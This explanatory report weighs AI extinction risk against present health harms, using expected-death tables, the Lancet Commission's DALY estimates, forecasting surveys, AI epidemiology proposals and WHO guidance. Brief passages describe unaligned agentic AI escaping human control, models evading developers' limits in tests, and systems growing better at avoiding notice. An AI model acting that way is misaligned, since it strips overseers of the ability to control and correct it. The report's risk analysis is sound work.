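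Suppose that a faulty AI tool kills 10,000 hospital patients every year, and that nobody disputes the figure. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people on Earth between 20 and 50 years from now. These numbers are invented. Extinction then accounts for eight million expected deaths, 16 times the 500,000 from the faulty tool over 50 years.

The ranking reverses easily, as the table shows.

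| Assumptions | Lives lost to the faulty tool | Expected lives lost to extinction | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years, living people only, 0.1% chance | 500,000 | 8 million | Extinction |
| The same, but only harms with recorded cases count | 500,000 | 0 | Faulty tool |
| 10 years ahead | 100,000 | 0 | Faulty tool |
| 10 years ahead, and the whole 0.1% falls within them | 100,000 | 8 million | Extinction |
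| 50 years, and the chance is one in 100,000 | 500,000 | 80,000 | Faulty tool |
| The same, plus 100 billion future people at full weight | 500,000 | 1.08 million | Extinction |

The second row applies the strictest evidence threshold. Extinction could never meet it, because a first case would leave no one to act on the evidence. A more reasonable ministry might accept expert estimates but discount them heavily. The faulty tool would rank first only if the ministry cut the probability of extinction from one in 1,000 to less than one in 16,000.

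The ten-year rows depend on when the danger begins. In 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2047, according to Armitage, so a start date 20 years away would have seemed reasonable. That date is much harder to defend now. Coxon wrote in 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A ten-year plan now has to address that possibility, even if the minister responsible disagrees with them.

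Counting future people changes the ranking only when the probability of extinction is very low. At one in 100,000, extinction would mean 80,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now, and the faulty tool ranks first. Adding the 100 billion people who would otherwise have lived moves extinction back to first. But someone who values a future life at a hundredth of a present one would get a total of only 90,000, and would still rank the faulty tool first.

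These comparisons rank harms, but a government has to choose between programmes, so it also matters how much harm each programme would prevent. A regulator could ban the tool and save all 500,000 patients. If the best available safety research would reduce the extinction risk by a twentieth, it would save an expected 400,000 of the people alive today, 100,000 fewer than the ban. How much research or any other effort can reduce the extinction risk is at least as uncertain as the risk itself.

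### The charge that extinction talk crowds out present harms

Many critics object to the emphasis on extinction without disputing any particular probability. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers that May to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial's two main charges: that doomsday talk is "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues, and that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

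*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a paper by five bioethicists in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, develops both charges. It argues that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they lead the ethical debate, because they profit from the technology. It adds that these companies are mostly in rich Western countries and may overlook what matters elsewhere.

Their examples of present harm are persuasive. In a preliminary study, GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. When asked how it knew so much about a diabetes drug, GPT-4 claimed to have a master's degree in public health. In Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, the average household generates no digital data, so developers who train AI on such data will know very little about Mozambicans.

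Much of the paper attacks longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Jecker and colleagues say its leading advocates are too narrow a group to speak for humanity. They contrast its utilitarian arithmetic with ubuntu, an African ethic that allows people to put those closest to them first. They also argue that people who never exist because AI killed everyone have not been wronged. If they are right, the worked example should exclude the 100 billion future people. But at a probability of 0.1%, the eight billion people alive now are enough to rank extinction first.

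Jecker and colleagues also argue from consistency. Nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections could threaten humanity too, and if they are at least as likely as AI to become existential, as the paper assumes, it would be odd to halt AI and do little about them. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins found that scholars mostly doubt that nuclear war or climate change would cause extinction directly, and Ord attributes more than half of all existential risk this century to AI. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they count against the paper's assumption. The consistency argument works better for large disasters short of extinction, where public health has the most expertise.

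Jecker and colleagues also cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, most of whom worried about near-term problems such as entrenched bias (58%) and easier fraud (55%). The poll is weak support because it was about the use of AI in science, and extinction is not an obvious answer to questions on that topic.

In the abstract, Jecker's group warns that a focus on extinction diverts attention from immediate threats. Their conclusion is milder, asking readers to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns and to weigh AI's benefits, including its help in finding two new antibiotics. They are blunter in their summary for the journal's blog, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), where they complain that catastrophe "sells too well". Not all bioethicists agreed. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024), published in the same journal, called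 for a "multigenerational bioethics". In September 2024 Jecker's group published another piece, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)*, whose title suggests their view had not softened.

The charge that extinction talk serves powerful firms has outlasted the 2023 debate. In *Prospect* in October 2026, Ball wrote that the AI industry has set the terms of discussion by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. This criticism has some merit. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that if the executives who signed the May 2023 statement believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres.

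But some of the loudest warnings have come from people with little to gain by helping the companies. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Coxon accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". A warning can also be true even if a firm profits from it. The firms' conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else assess the danger, but it is very weak evidence about how large the danger is.

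### Why an unlikely catastrophe still needs assessment

The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* within weeks, in a draft written with Matthew Connelly (Price and Connelly 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). He published a fuller version in 2024. His principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be for anyone to safely ignore it.

Hospital emergency departments already work this way. They treat many people with suspected heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because sending home one real case would be much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set extinction aside, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet it. This resembles the strong precautionary principle, except that when a risk meets Price's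 threshold, people only have to take it seriously and don't have to stop building anything.

Price uses examples from engineering to suggest how low the acceptable risk from AI should be. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the real figure was closer to one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit for AI.

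A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, as many as the faulty tool in the worked example causes in a month. A risk can therefore be well worth investigating by Price's rule and still rank low among a health ministry's priorities. His argument succeeds against *Nature*'s demand to stop talking about doomsday, but it does not show that extinction should come first, and Jecker and colleagues could accept it without changing their conclusion.

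The obvious objection to the rule is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone could block any project by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price answers that decision-makers have to rely on experts to tell credible threats from invented ones, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

So a great deal depends on which experts to trust, and Jecker's point about conflicts of interest matters most here. Price notes that the concerned scientists include academics such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. He also thinks attacks on a messenger's motives are mostly irrelevant unless they bear on the messenger's credibility. They do bear on it to some extent here, at least for people whose employers sell AI.

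### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments to test whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. They recruited 10,800 people in total, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

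The researchers showed each participant in the main treatment groups five news headlines with opening paragraphs. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

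Reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about it. On a five-point scale, it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall. The 0.12-point rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

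One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read headlines about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In the second study, the same headlines also made immediate harms seem more likely, though again not significantly after correction. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence against a large effect on readers. In the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

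The experiments cannot settle the whole dispute. Participants read a few headlines once, while *Nature* was complaining about months of coverage. More importantly, the critics worry mainly about how officials, funders and researchers use limited time and money. Members of the public can worry about two risks at once more easily than a regulator can write two laws. Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that the public debate should not be "either-or".

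Brookings, a Washington research institute, reported that international AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the 2025 summit in Paris. Brookings approved of the shift because resources were limited, although it wanted policymakers to understand the risk. This supports the critics' assumption that extinction and other harms compete for officials' time, and suggests that extinction was getting less of that time by 2025.

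*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

The authors take the risk of extinction seriously and recommend campaigning on everyday harms to build support for rules that would also reduce that risk. That would reverse *Nature*'s complaint, since present harms would draw attention to extinction. This strategy also gives health groups a reason to ask what their partners want before joining a campaign. The test took place before the public alarm of September 2026, so it may underestimate how many people would now respond to talk of extinction.

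### Where public health writers end up

Health writers who accept the whole spectrum of harms still disagree about priorities. Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, sees no need to choose among these harms. He worries that AI companies will serve rich countries first, that biased algorithms will deny insurance to minorities, and that AI could escape human control. He proposes a single global treaty that would ban the worst uses, such as autonomous weapons, and hold companies and governments accountable for the rest. He thinks health professionals could help because of their experience with the tobacco convention.

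A single treaty is attractive if the same failures of oversight cause both kinds of harm. It could also be very slow. Governments might agree quickly on rules for testing hospital software but argue for years about limits on AGI, and a single treaty would delay the software rules until they agreed on the limits.

Magnavita (2026), in *Superintelligence*, comes to the subject from occupational medicine. He expects AI to make workplaces safer, help old people stay in their own homes and rationalise health spending. He also describes a race between great powers and large companies for a system that would surpass people at every cognitive task, which he says authoritative critics consider a grave threat. The benefits that a halt would forgo look larger in his article than in most writing on extinction. Armitage considers much the same spectrum of harms but gives most of his attention to AGI,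 and he wants health workers to form a coalition modelled on the physicians' campaign against nuclear war.

Varma ranks the harms most explicitly. He currently worries most about chatbots' effect on mental health and suicide, because people already use them for companionship and plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame them for deaths. Varma, who has led responses to outbreaks on three continents, still thinks the next pandemic is more likely to come from animals than from a laboratory, but he says AI is developing so fast that his assessment changes daily. He considers the probability of an extinction-level event low, but adds that "low is not zero" and wants health agencies to prepare for rare catastrophes while they deal with everyday harms.

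Varma does not say how low. Most people would consider a probability of one in 10,000 low, but in the worked example, extinction at that probability would still rank above a tool that killed 10,000 patients a year for 50 years.

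## Counting AI among the threats to population health

The worked example above used invented death tolls, but some health researchers have tried to supply real numbers. In October 2026, a commission set up by the British medical journal *The Lancet* made the most ambitious attempt, comparing AI with 16 other threats to health over the rest of the century. The commission had to rely on forecasts because an AI catastrophe has never happened. Smaller projects aim to measure AI's current effects on people's health or to catch its mistakes before they hurt anyone.

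### How a DALY works

A count of deaths treats a 90-year-old and a 15-year-old alike, and it leaves out illnesses that do not kill. Health researchers therefore use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, and the total for any disease has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

The years of life lost are the gap between a person's age at death and the age they could have hoped to reach. Researchers calculate the years lived with disability by multiplying the length of an illness by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). They derive the weights from surveys in which people judge which of two described patients is healthier. With a reference lifespan of 85, someone who dies at 30 loses 55 years. Someone who has depression for five years, at a weight of 0.4, loses two. The two cases add up to 57 DALYs.

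Counting disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) instead of deaths can change which AI harm looks worse. Suppose a faulty hospital AI tool kills 10,000 patients a year who would each have lived another ten years, and chatbots cause 2,000 suicides a year among 15-year-olds who would each have lived another 70. The tool kills five times as many people, but it accounts for 100,000 DALYs and the suicides account for 140,000.

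Christopher Murray, an American physician and economist, helped devise the DALY in the early 1990s. He now directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which leads the standard worldwide estimates. In *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), the institute and its collaborators estimated that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023 (range 2.57 to 3.08 billion).

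### Seventeen threats

Murray also co-chairs the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health with Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund. They announced it in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. IHME (2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections as subjects, and allowed for other threats "that emerge". The list did not include AI, so the commissioners evidently took it up later. They may have been responding to the doctors' paper of May 2023, the extinction statement, or simply the spread of chatbots.

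*Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview summary from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls malicious use of AI a "wildcard". According to the summary, the commission first planned to present its report in February at the Munich Security Conference. The launch took place on 11 October 2026 at the World Health Summit in Berlin.

The commissioners defined threats as the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. For each threat, they modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100 and took the difference. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the result "amenable" DALYs. A disease that would kill the same number of people whatever governments did would score zero, even if that number were very large.

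The commission arranged 17 threats in a pyramid. Only nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI are at the top, as threats that could cause human extinction before 2100. Below them are 15 "major catastrophic" threats that could each cause more than a billion amenable DALYs, about the burden of two COVID-19 pandemics. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that obesity has the largest avoidable burden of the 15, at 23.1 billion DALYs, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality. The others include smoking, air pollution, natural pandemics and cuts to health aid.

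The health commission therefore used two standards in its pyramid, ranking AI and nuclear war by whether they could end humanity and everything else by disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). It had set out to put all threats on one scale but ended up treating extinction as a special case, much as existential risk researchers do.

The commission was also selective about which extinction risks to include. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they were so unlikely to cause extinction this century. It left out mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it was too early to quantify the danger. The same could be said of an AI that escapes human control, but the commission included it, probably because forecasters had already produced a numerical estimate of the risk from AI.

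The three main recommendations apply to all the threats, and none would limit the development of AI. The commission wants governments to build health systems that are ready for the threats, spend much more on innovation, and create a body to keep the estimates up to date.

### Where the odds came from

The commission took its probabilities from other sources because there are no past human extinctions to study. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces them to a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts for the odds of various catastrophes by 2100. The superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 0.4%. The AI specialists put it at 3%.

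Cribb's *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (2026) gives a collective estimate of 10% instead. Anderson's figures are more likely to be right because they match the tournament's published results.

The tournament's forecasts also predate ChatGPT, and AI has advanced enormously since. That progress could matter a lot, because the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the extinction risk when the organisers asked them to assume that AGI or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. As Anderson points out, that is over three times what the commission's AI experts gave for the whole century. Hubinger's estimate is one person's judgement, but he had seen four more years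 of progress.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and economies, most of which had answers within a year or so. Nobody has a record of forecasting events 78 years ahead. The commissioners seem to have recognised this, since Cribb reports that they called their conclusion about the likelihood of catastrophe "tenuous". *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026), from the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24, reports that the journal's editors compared the possible harm to an apocalypse in an accompanying editorial. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) included that warning in its summary, along with the statement that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low".

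"Malicious use" is a misleading name for what the commission studied. At the launch, Kanem gave biological weapons as an example, and much of the press coverage focused on them. 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), an article on a large Chinese news portal, said such weapons were the only route to extinction that the commission recognised. But Cribb quotes passages that describe several others, including attacks on financial systems and the collapse of governments. The last is loss of control through "the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning an AGI that acts on its own in pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. This could happen without anyone acting maliciously. The tournament's odds were for extinction caused by AI in general, so the 3% figure is not the chance that terrorists will use AI to kill everyone.

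Existential risk research also influenced how the commission described the subject. Cribb quotes two sentences from the commission's report, about how to group the possible causes of extinction and how unlikely they have been historically. Both match the abstract of ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, almost word for word. This is strong evidence that extinction researchers influenced a public health body, and there is much less sign of influence in the other direction.

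The commission also went beyond the precautionary argument of Federspiel and colleagues. Calculating amenable DALYs requires a probability, which the commission multiplied by the size of the loss, as Bostrom does.

### The total for AI

An article on 凤凰网 reports that malicious use of AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) by 2100. For nuclear conflict, it reports about 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths. The article takes these totals from another source, and its mistake about biological weapons is a good reason to check them.

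The AI total is at least plausible. If everyone now alive died at once and lost 45 years of life on average, the eight billion deaths would amount to 360 billion DALYs, more than the 246 billion that the commission forecasts from all causes by 2100. The specialists' 3% chance of such a loss gives an expected loss of 10.8 billion, close to the reported total. The superforecasters' 0.4% chance gives only 1.4 billion. The commission's model must be more complicated than this and probably includes disasters that leave survivors, so the match could be a coincidence. Even so, the total could easily have been several times smaller if the commission had preferred the superforecasters to the specialists.

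The nuclear figures are less consistent with each other. They imply about 70 lost years of life per death, too many for a cross-section of the world's population. Either most of the dead would be children, perhaps in a famine, or the two numbers measure different things.

According to the article's headline, AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. That does not follow from two DALY totals that differ by about a tenth, but it does agree with the tournament's superforecasters, who thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. However, they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a lesser catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity (4%, against about 2% for AI).

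Spread over 75 years, 10.4 billion DALYs is about 139 million a year. The table compares this with other threats, using Dockrill's figure for obesity and Cribb's for climate change. Cribb's figure is the difference between high and low emissions.

| Threat | DALYs, 2025–2100 | Yearly average | Compared with the 2023 burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | 308 million | 11% |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion | 139 million | 5% |
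| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | 125 million | 4% |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 25 million | 1% |

The rows cannot be added together, because the commission estimated each threat separately and many of them harm the same people.

*Global incidence, prevalence, years lived with disability (YLDs), disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs)* (2024) attributes 212 million DALYs to COVID-19 in 2021. The AI average is about two-thirds of that, every year for the rest of the century. But no single year is likely to look like the average, because in most futures an AI catastrophe never happens and the loss is zero, while in a few it is hundreds of billions of DALYs at once. A government could reasonably use the average to decide how much to spend on prevention, as a homeowner might insure against fire, but not to decide how many hospital beds it needs.

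The 2023 burden also rests on far better evidence. Researchers estimated it from death certificates, hospital records and surveys, using models to fill the gaps. Its range, from 2.57 to 3.08 billion, spans more than three times the AI average, but better data could narrow it, and no such data exist for extinction.

DALYs are also poorly suited to measuring extinction. They count only years lost by people who have lived, so they leave out the generations who would never be born, which longtermists consider most of the loss.

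Counting in DALYs can even make extinction look partly beneficial. Dockrill reports that better education lowers the commission's forecast burden partly by slowing population growth, since fewer people means less illness. The commission's baseline averages about 3.3 billion DALYs a year. If everyone died in 2050, there would be no disease for the next 50 years, and a literal calculation would subtract some 164 billion DALYs from the catastrophe's toll. Because nobody would defend that result, researchers who apply DALYs to extinction need an extra rule that they would not need for malaria.

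### Measuring exposure to AI

In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary use of AI and argue that AI has become a determinant of health. They argue that epidemiologists lack established methods for studying it, though they have them for air pollution, diet and tobacco. Most existing experiments give people a single task, such as reading an argument that an AI wrote, and measure the short-term effect. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory.

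Their main idea comes from air pollution research, which distinguishes the pollution in a city's air from the amount one resident breathes in. Ambient AI exposure comes from systems that other people or institutions run, such as software that decides insurance claims or sets the order in which an emergency department sees patients. It can make someone who has never used a chatbot wait longer for a doctor. Personal AI exposure comes from direct use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Regulation is the natural remedy for ambient exposure, while education can help with personal exposure. Unlike dirty air, both kinds of exposure can also improve health.

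AI can play four roles in an epidemiological study:

| Role | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI affects health directly | Daily use of a companion chatbot changes a teenager's risk of depression |
| Confounder | AI affects both the suspected cause and the outcome | An algorithm influences what teenagers see on social media and also how they feel |
| Mediator | AI passes on the effect of something else | Richer people buy better AI tools and so get better health advice |
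| Effect modifier | AI makes another effect stronger or weaker | Good software reduces the mistakes caused by a doctor's inexperience |

Researchers can reach wrong conclusions if they misidentify AI's role. For example, if AI tools are a mediator, meaning one of the ways income affects health, a study that adjusts for AI use will underestimate income's effect. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence yet that AI acts as a mediator or an effect modifier.

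One proposed study would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression, and measure their chatbot use over 12 months from their own reports and phone logs. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, identified by a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. Researchers would adjust for mental health at the start, family circumstances, friendships and social media use.

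The hardest problem is that teenagers who are becoming depressed may turn to chatbots for support, so heavy users would have more depression even if the chatbots had no effect or helped a little. Chatbots may also do harm by taking up time that a teenager would have spent with friends or asleep, regardless of what they write. The company may update the chatbot several times during the year, so the results could describe a product that no longer exists.

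Epidemiologists usually assume that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else, but one teenager's activity can change what an algorithm shows to friends. Vaccines break this assumption too, and researchers have methods for dealing with that. Epidemiologists also usually assume that everyone in a treatment group receives the same treatment, but a chatbot adapts to each user, which is harder to account for.

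Policy changes may give better evidence than studies that follow volunteers. If a company tightened its safety filters on a particular date, or one American state restricted companion chatbots for minors and its neighbour did not, researchers could compare depression rates before and after the change, or between the two states. Parikh and colleagues recommend using such natural experiments to estimate AI's effects on health.

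Researchers could use a finding from any of these studies to estimate DALYs. Suppose that heavy chatbot use caused one extra case of depression for every 100 users, and that each case lasted six months at a disability weight of 0.4. Ten million heavy users would then have 100,000 extra cases and lose 20,000 DALYs. That is far below the commission's figure of 139 million a year for AI, but it would be based on recorded illness, and another team could check it by repeating the study.

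Parikh's group has not carried out the study. The group's data come from a nationally representative survey of 1,163 American adults about how often and why they used AI. In the survey, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Black adults were the most likely to use AI for health, at 30%, compared with 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults. The group suspects that this reflects greater illness and less affordable care rather than preference, and warns that some groups had few respondents.

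These results show who would be affected first if health chatbots turned out to be useful or dangerous. They do not cover anyone's health afterwards, and questions about personal use cannot capture ambient exposure. The survey does have an advantage over companies' records, which include only people who use their products. Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI from those records alone to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

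### Looking for errors before anyone is hurt

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025; accepted by *AI & Society* in July 2026) proposes studying AI's answers instead of its users. Its premise is that nobody can reliably explain why a large model gives a particular answer. Epidemiologists have faced similar ignorance. John Snow acted against cholera without knowing that a bacterium caused it, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism.

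Under the proposal, a second AI model would reduce each exchange between a professional and an AI system to eight fields: the task, the recommendation, the reasons for it, the severity of harm if it is wrong, its fit with the relevant policies, the strength of the evidence for it, whether the professional overrode it, and what replaced it. For instance, a bank employee might ask whether to approve a mortgage, and the AI might recommend refusal because the applicant has not held a job for long. That could fit the bank's policy but score low on evidence, because a short employment history predicts default poorly once income is stable. The low score would prompt the employee to review the recommendation.

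A bank can learn very little from one such case. But if thousands of records showed that a certain kind of recommendation was usually based on weak evidence, the bank could stop relying on such recommendations before working out what had gone wrong inside the model. A hospital could do the same with advice on cancer treatment.

The comparison with Snow and Doll makes the proposal look stronger than it is at this stage. Snow and Doll knew who had died and looked for what the dead had in common. Tempest-Walters would start with scores that may or may not predict harm, and leaves comparing them with real outcomes to later research. So far, a small test has shown that the scoring model gives the same scores when run twice, which it could do even if those scores were consistently wrong.

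Tempest-Walters also admits that the method is circular, since one opaque model would be judging another. If both had learned the same medical error, the judging model might approve it every time. Detailed scoring rules and reference documents should help, but only comparing the scores with patient outcomes could show that they are meaningful.

The method applies only where there is established evidence, a set of policies and a responsible professional who can overrule the AI. Many hospitals and banks meet these conditions. The method does not cover teenagers talking to companion chatbots, for whom Parikh's approach is more useful, or people who use AI to plan attacks.

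Both projects also deal with a narrower kind of uncertainty than the precautionary principle does. Snow did not know which organism caused cholera, but he could see that people were dying of it. People disagree about whether AI will ever cause extinction, and no study of existing users can settle that.

### Harm that has never happened

Estimates of such a harm depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all subject experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

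Using the concerned group's figure in the rough calculation above would give AI a burden of 72 billion DALYs, about three times that of obesity. Using the sceptics' figure would give about 430 million, below the commission's billion-DALY threshold. The calculation exaggerates the gap a little, because some existential catastrophes would leave survivors. Still, no measurement in the Global Burden of Disease study is uncertain by a factor of more than 150.

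Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, explains that forecasts can go wrong by treating linked steps as independent. A dangerous AI has to be built, then deployed, then defeat the safeguards against it, and forecasters are tempted to guess a probability for each step and multiply. If each step has a 10% chance, this gives one in 1,000. But if the kind of company that would build such a system would also be certain to deploy it carelessly, and the safeguards would then certainly fail, the chance is one in ten.

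Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, goes further, arguing that odds of 10% or 20% for an AI catastrophe are unscientific because they can be neither falsified nor verified. Khlaaf, quoted by 凤凰网, was talking about such odds in general rather than the commission's. The argument holds for any single forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm it, and survival would be consistent with almost any number below 100%. But some forecasts may still deserve more weight than others, and governments cannot avoid making them, since a health minister who spends nothing on the danger is also acting on a guess about how likely it is.

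Researchers can at least improve how they collect expert opinion. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated how severe various AI risks would be by 2030 in ten areas of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. They judged dangerous capabilities, competition between developers and weaponisation to be the most severe. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM, describes the technique, known as the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave their ratings anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. This stops a famous professor from dominating the discussion, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

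Another improvement is to ask about events whose outcomes will soon be known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. It also asked about smaller disasters, losses from cybercrime and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Within a few years, researchers will know who answered the smaller questions well. Those people's answers to the larger questions will deserve more attention, although someone who predicts cybercrime well might be no better than anyone else at predicting extinction.

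Nuclear risk offers a model for collecting evidence before a catastrophe. Two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, but according to Cribb, the commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. The AI equivalents might include blocked attempts to use a model for an attack, and tests in which a model evades its developers' limits. These events recur, so researchers can count them, and the monitoring body the commission wants could publish annual totals. A rising count would be a reason to worry unless it only reflected better detection. A falling count would be harder to interpret, because AI systems might have become safer or only better at avoiding notice.

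## What the World Health Organization has said about AI risk

Governments usually turn to the World Health Organization (WHO) on health threats, and it has issued advice on AI since 2021. That advice comes from three groups with different authority, though press reports can make all of it look like WHO's position. WHO's own staff, known as the Secretariat, write guidance in its name, usually with a panel of advisers. Outside experts make recommendations that WHO helps to publicise. The member states pass resolutions at the World Health Assembly every May. Only the resolutions commit governments to anything, and that commitment is political, not legal.

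### Advice on AI in health care

WHO's first full guidance on AI, published in June 2021, was about AI used for health. Twenty experts agreed on six principles, which WHO repeated in its successor, WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024):

1. Protect people's autonomy.
2. Promote well-being, safety and the public interest.
3. Make AI transparent and explainable.
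4. Make sure that someone is responsible for it.
5. Include everyone and treat them fairly.
6. Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.

Almost any developer could endorse these principles, but the recommendations that came with them were more demanding. WHO wanted regulators to insist on evidence from randomised trials, since a system can do well on existing data and still fail in a hospital. It wanted independent auditors to check assessments of each system's effects before and after its introduction. It also raised the idea of licensing or certifying people who develop "high-risk" AI.

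None of this was binding. *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* (Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag, 2025) compared guidelines from WHO, UNESCO and a European Union expert group. It found that international guidelines on AI still relied on broad principles, and concluded that public health needed specific laws.

In a statement on 16 May 2023, WHO (2023) expressed concern that people were not consistently treating large language models such as ChatGPT with the caution they would normally apply to a new technology. It was worried about biased training data, confident but wrong answers, leaks of private data and convincing health disinformation. It proposed measuring "clear evidence of benefit" before the models were widely used in routine care. The statement was a departmental news item and created no obligations.

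WHO urged caution partly because hasty adoption might "erode trust in AI" and so delay its benefits.

In January 2024 WHO followed the statement with guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle images and other data as well as text. The guidance contains more than 40 recommendations "for consideration" by governments, technology companies and health care providers, according to *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, an article in the laboratory trade magazine MLO. WHO divided the duties among the firm that develops a model, the firm that turns it into a product and the organisation that uses the product.

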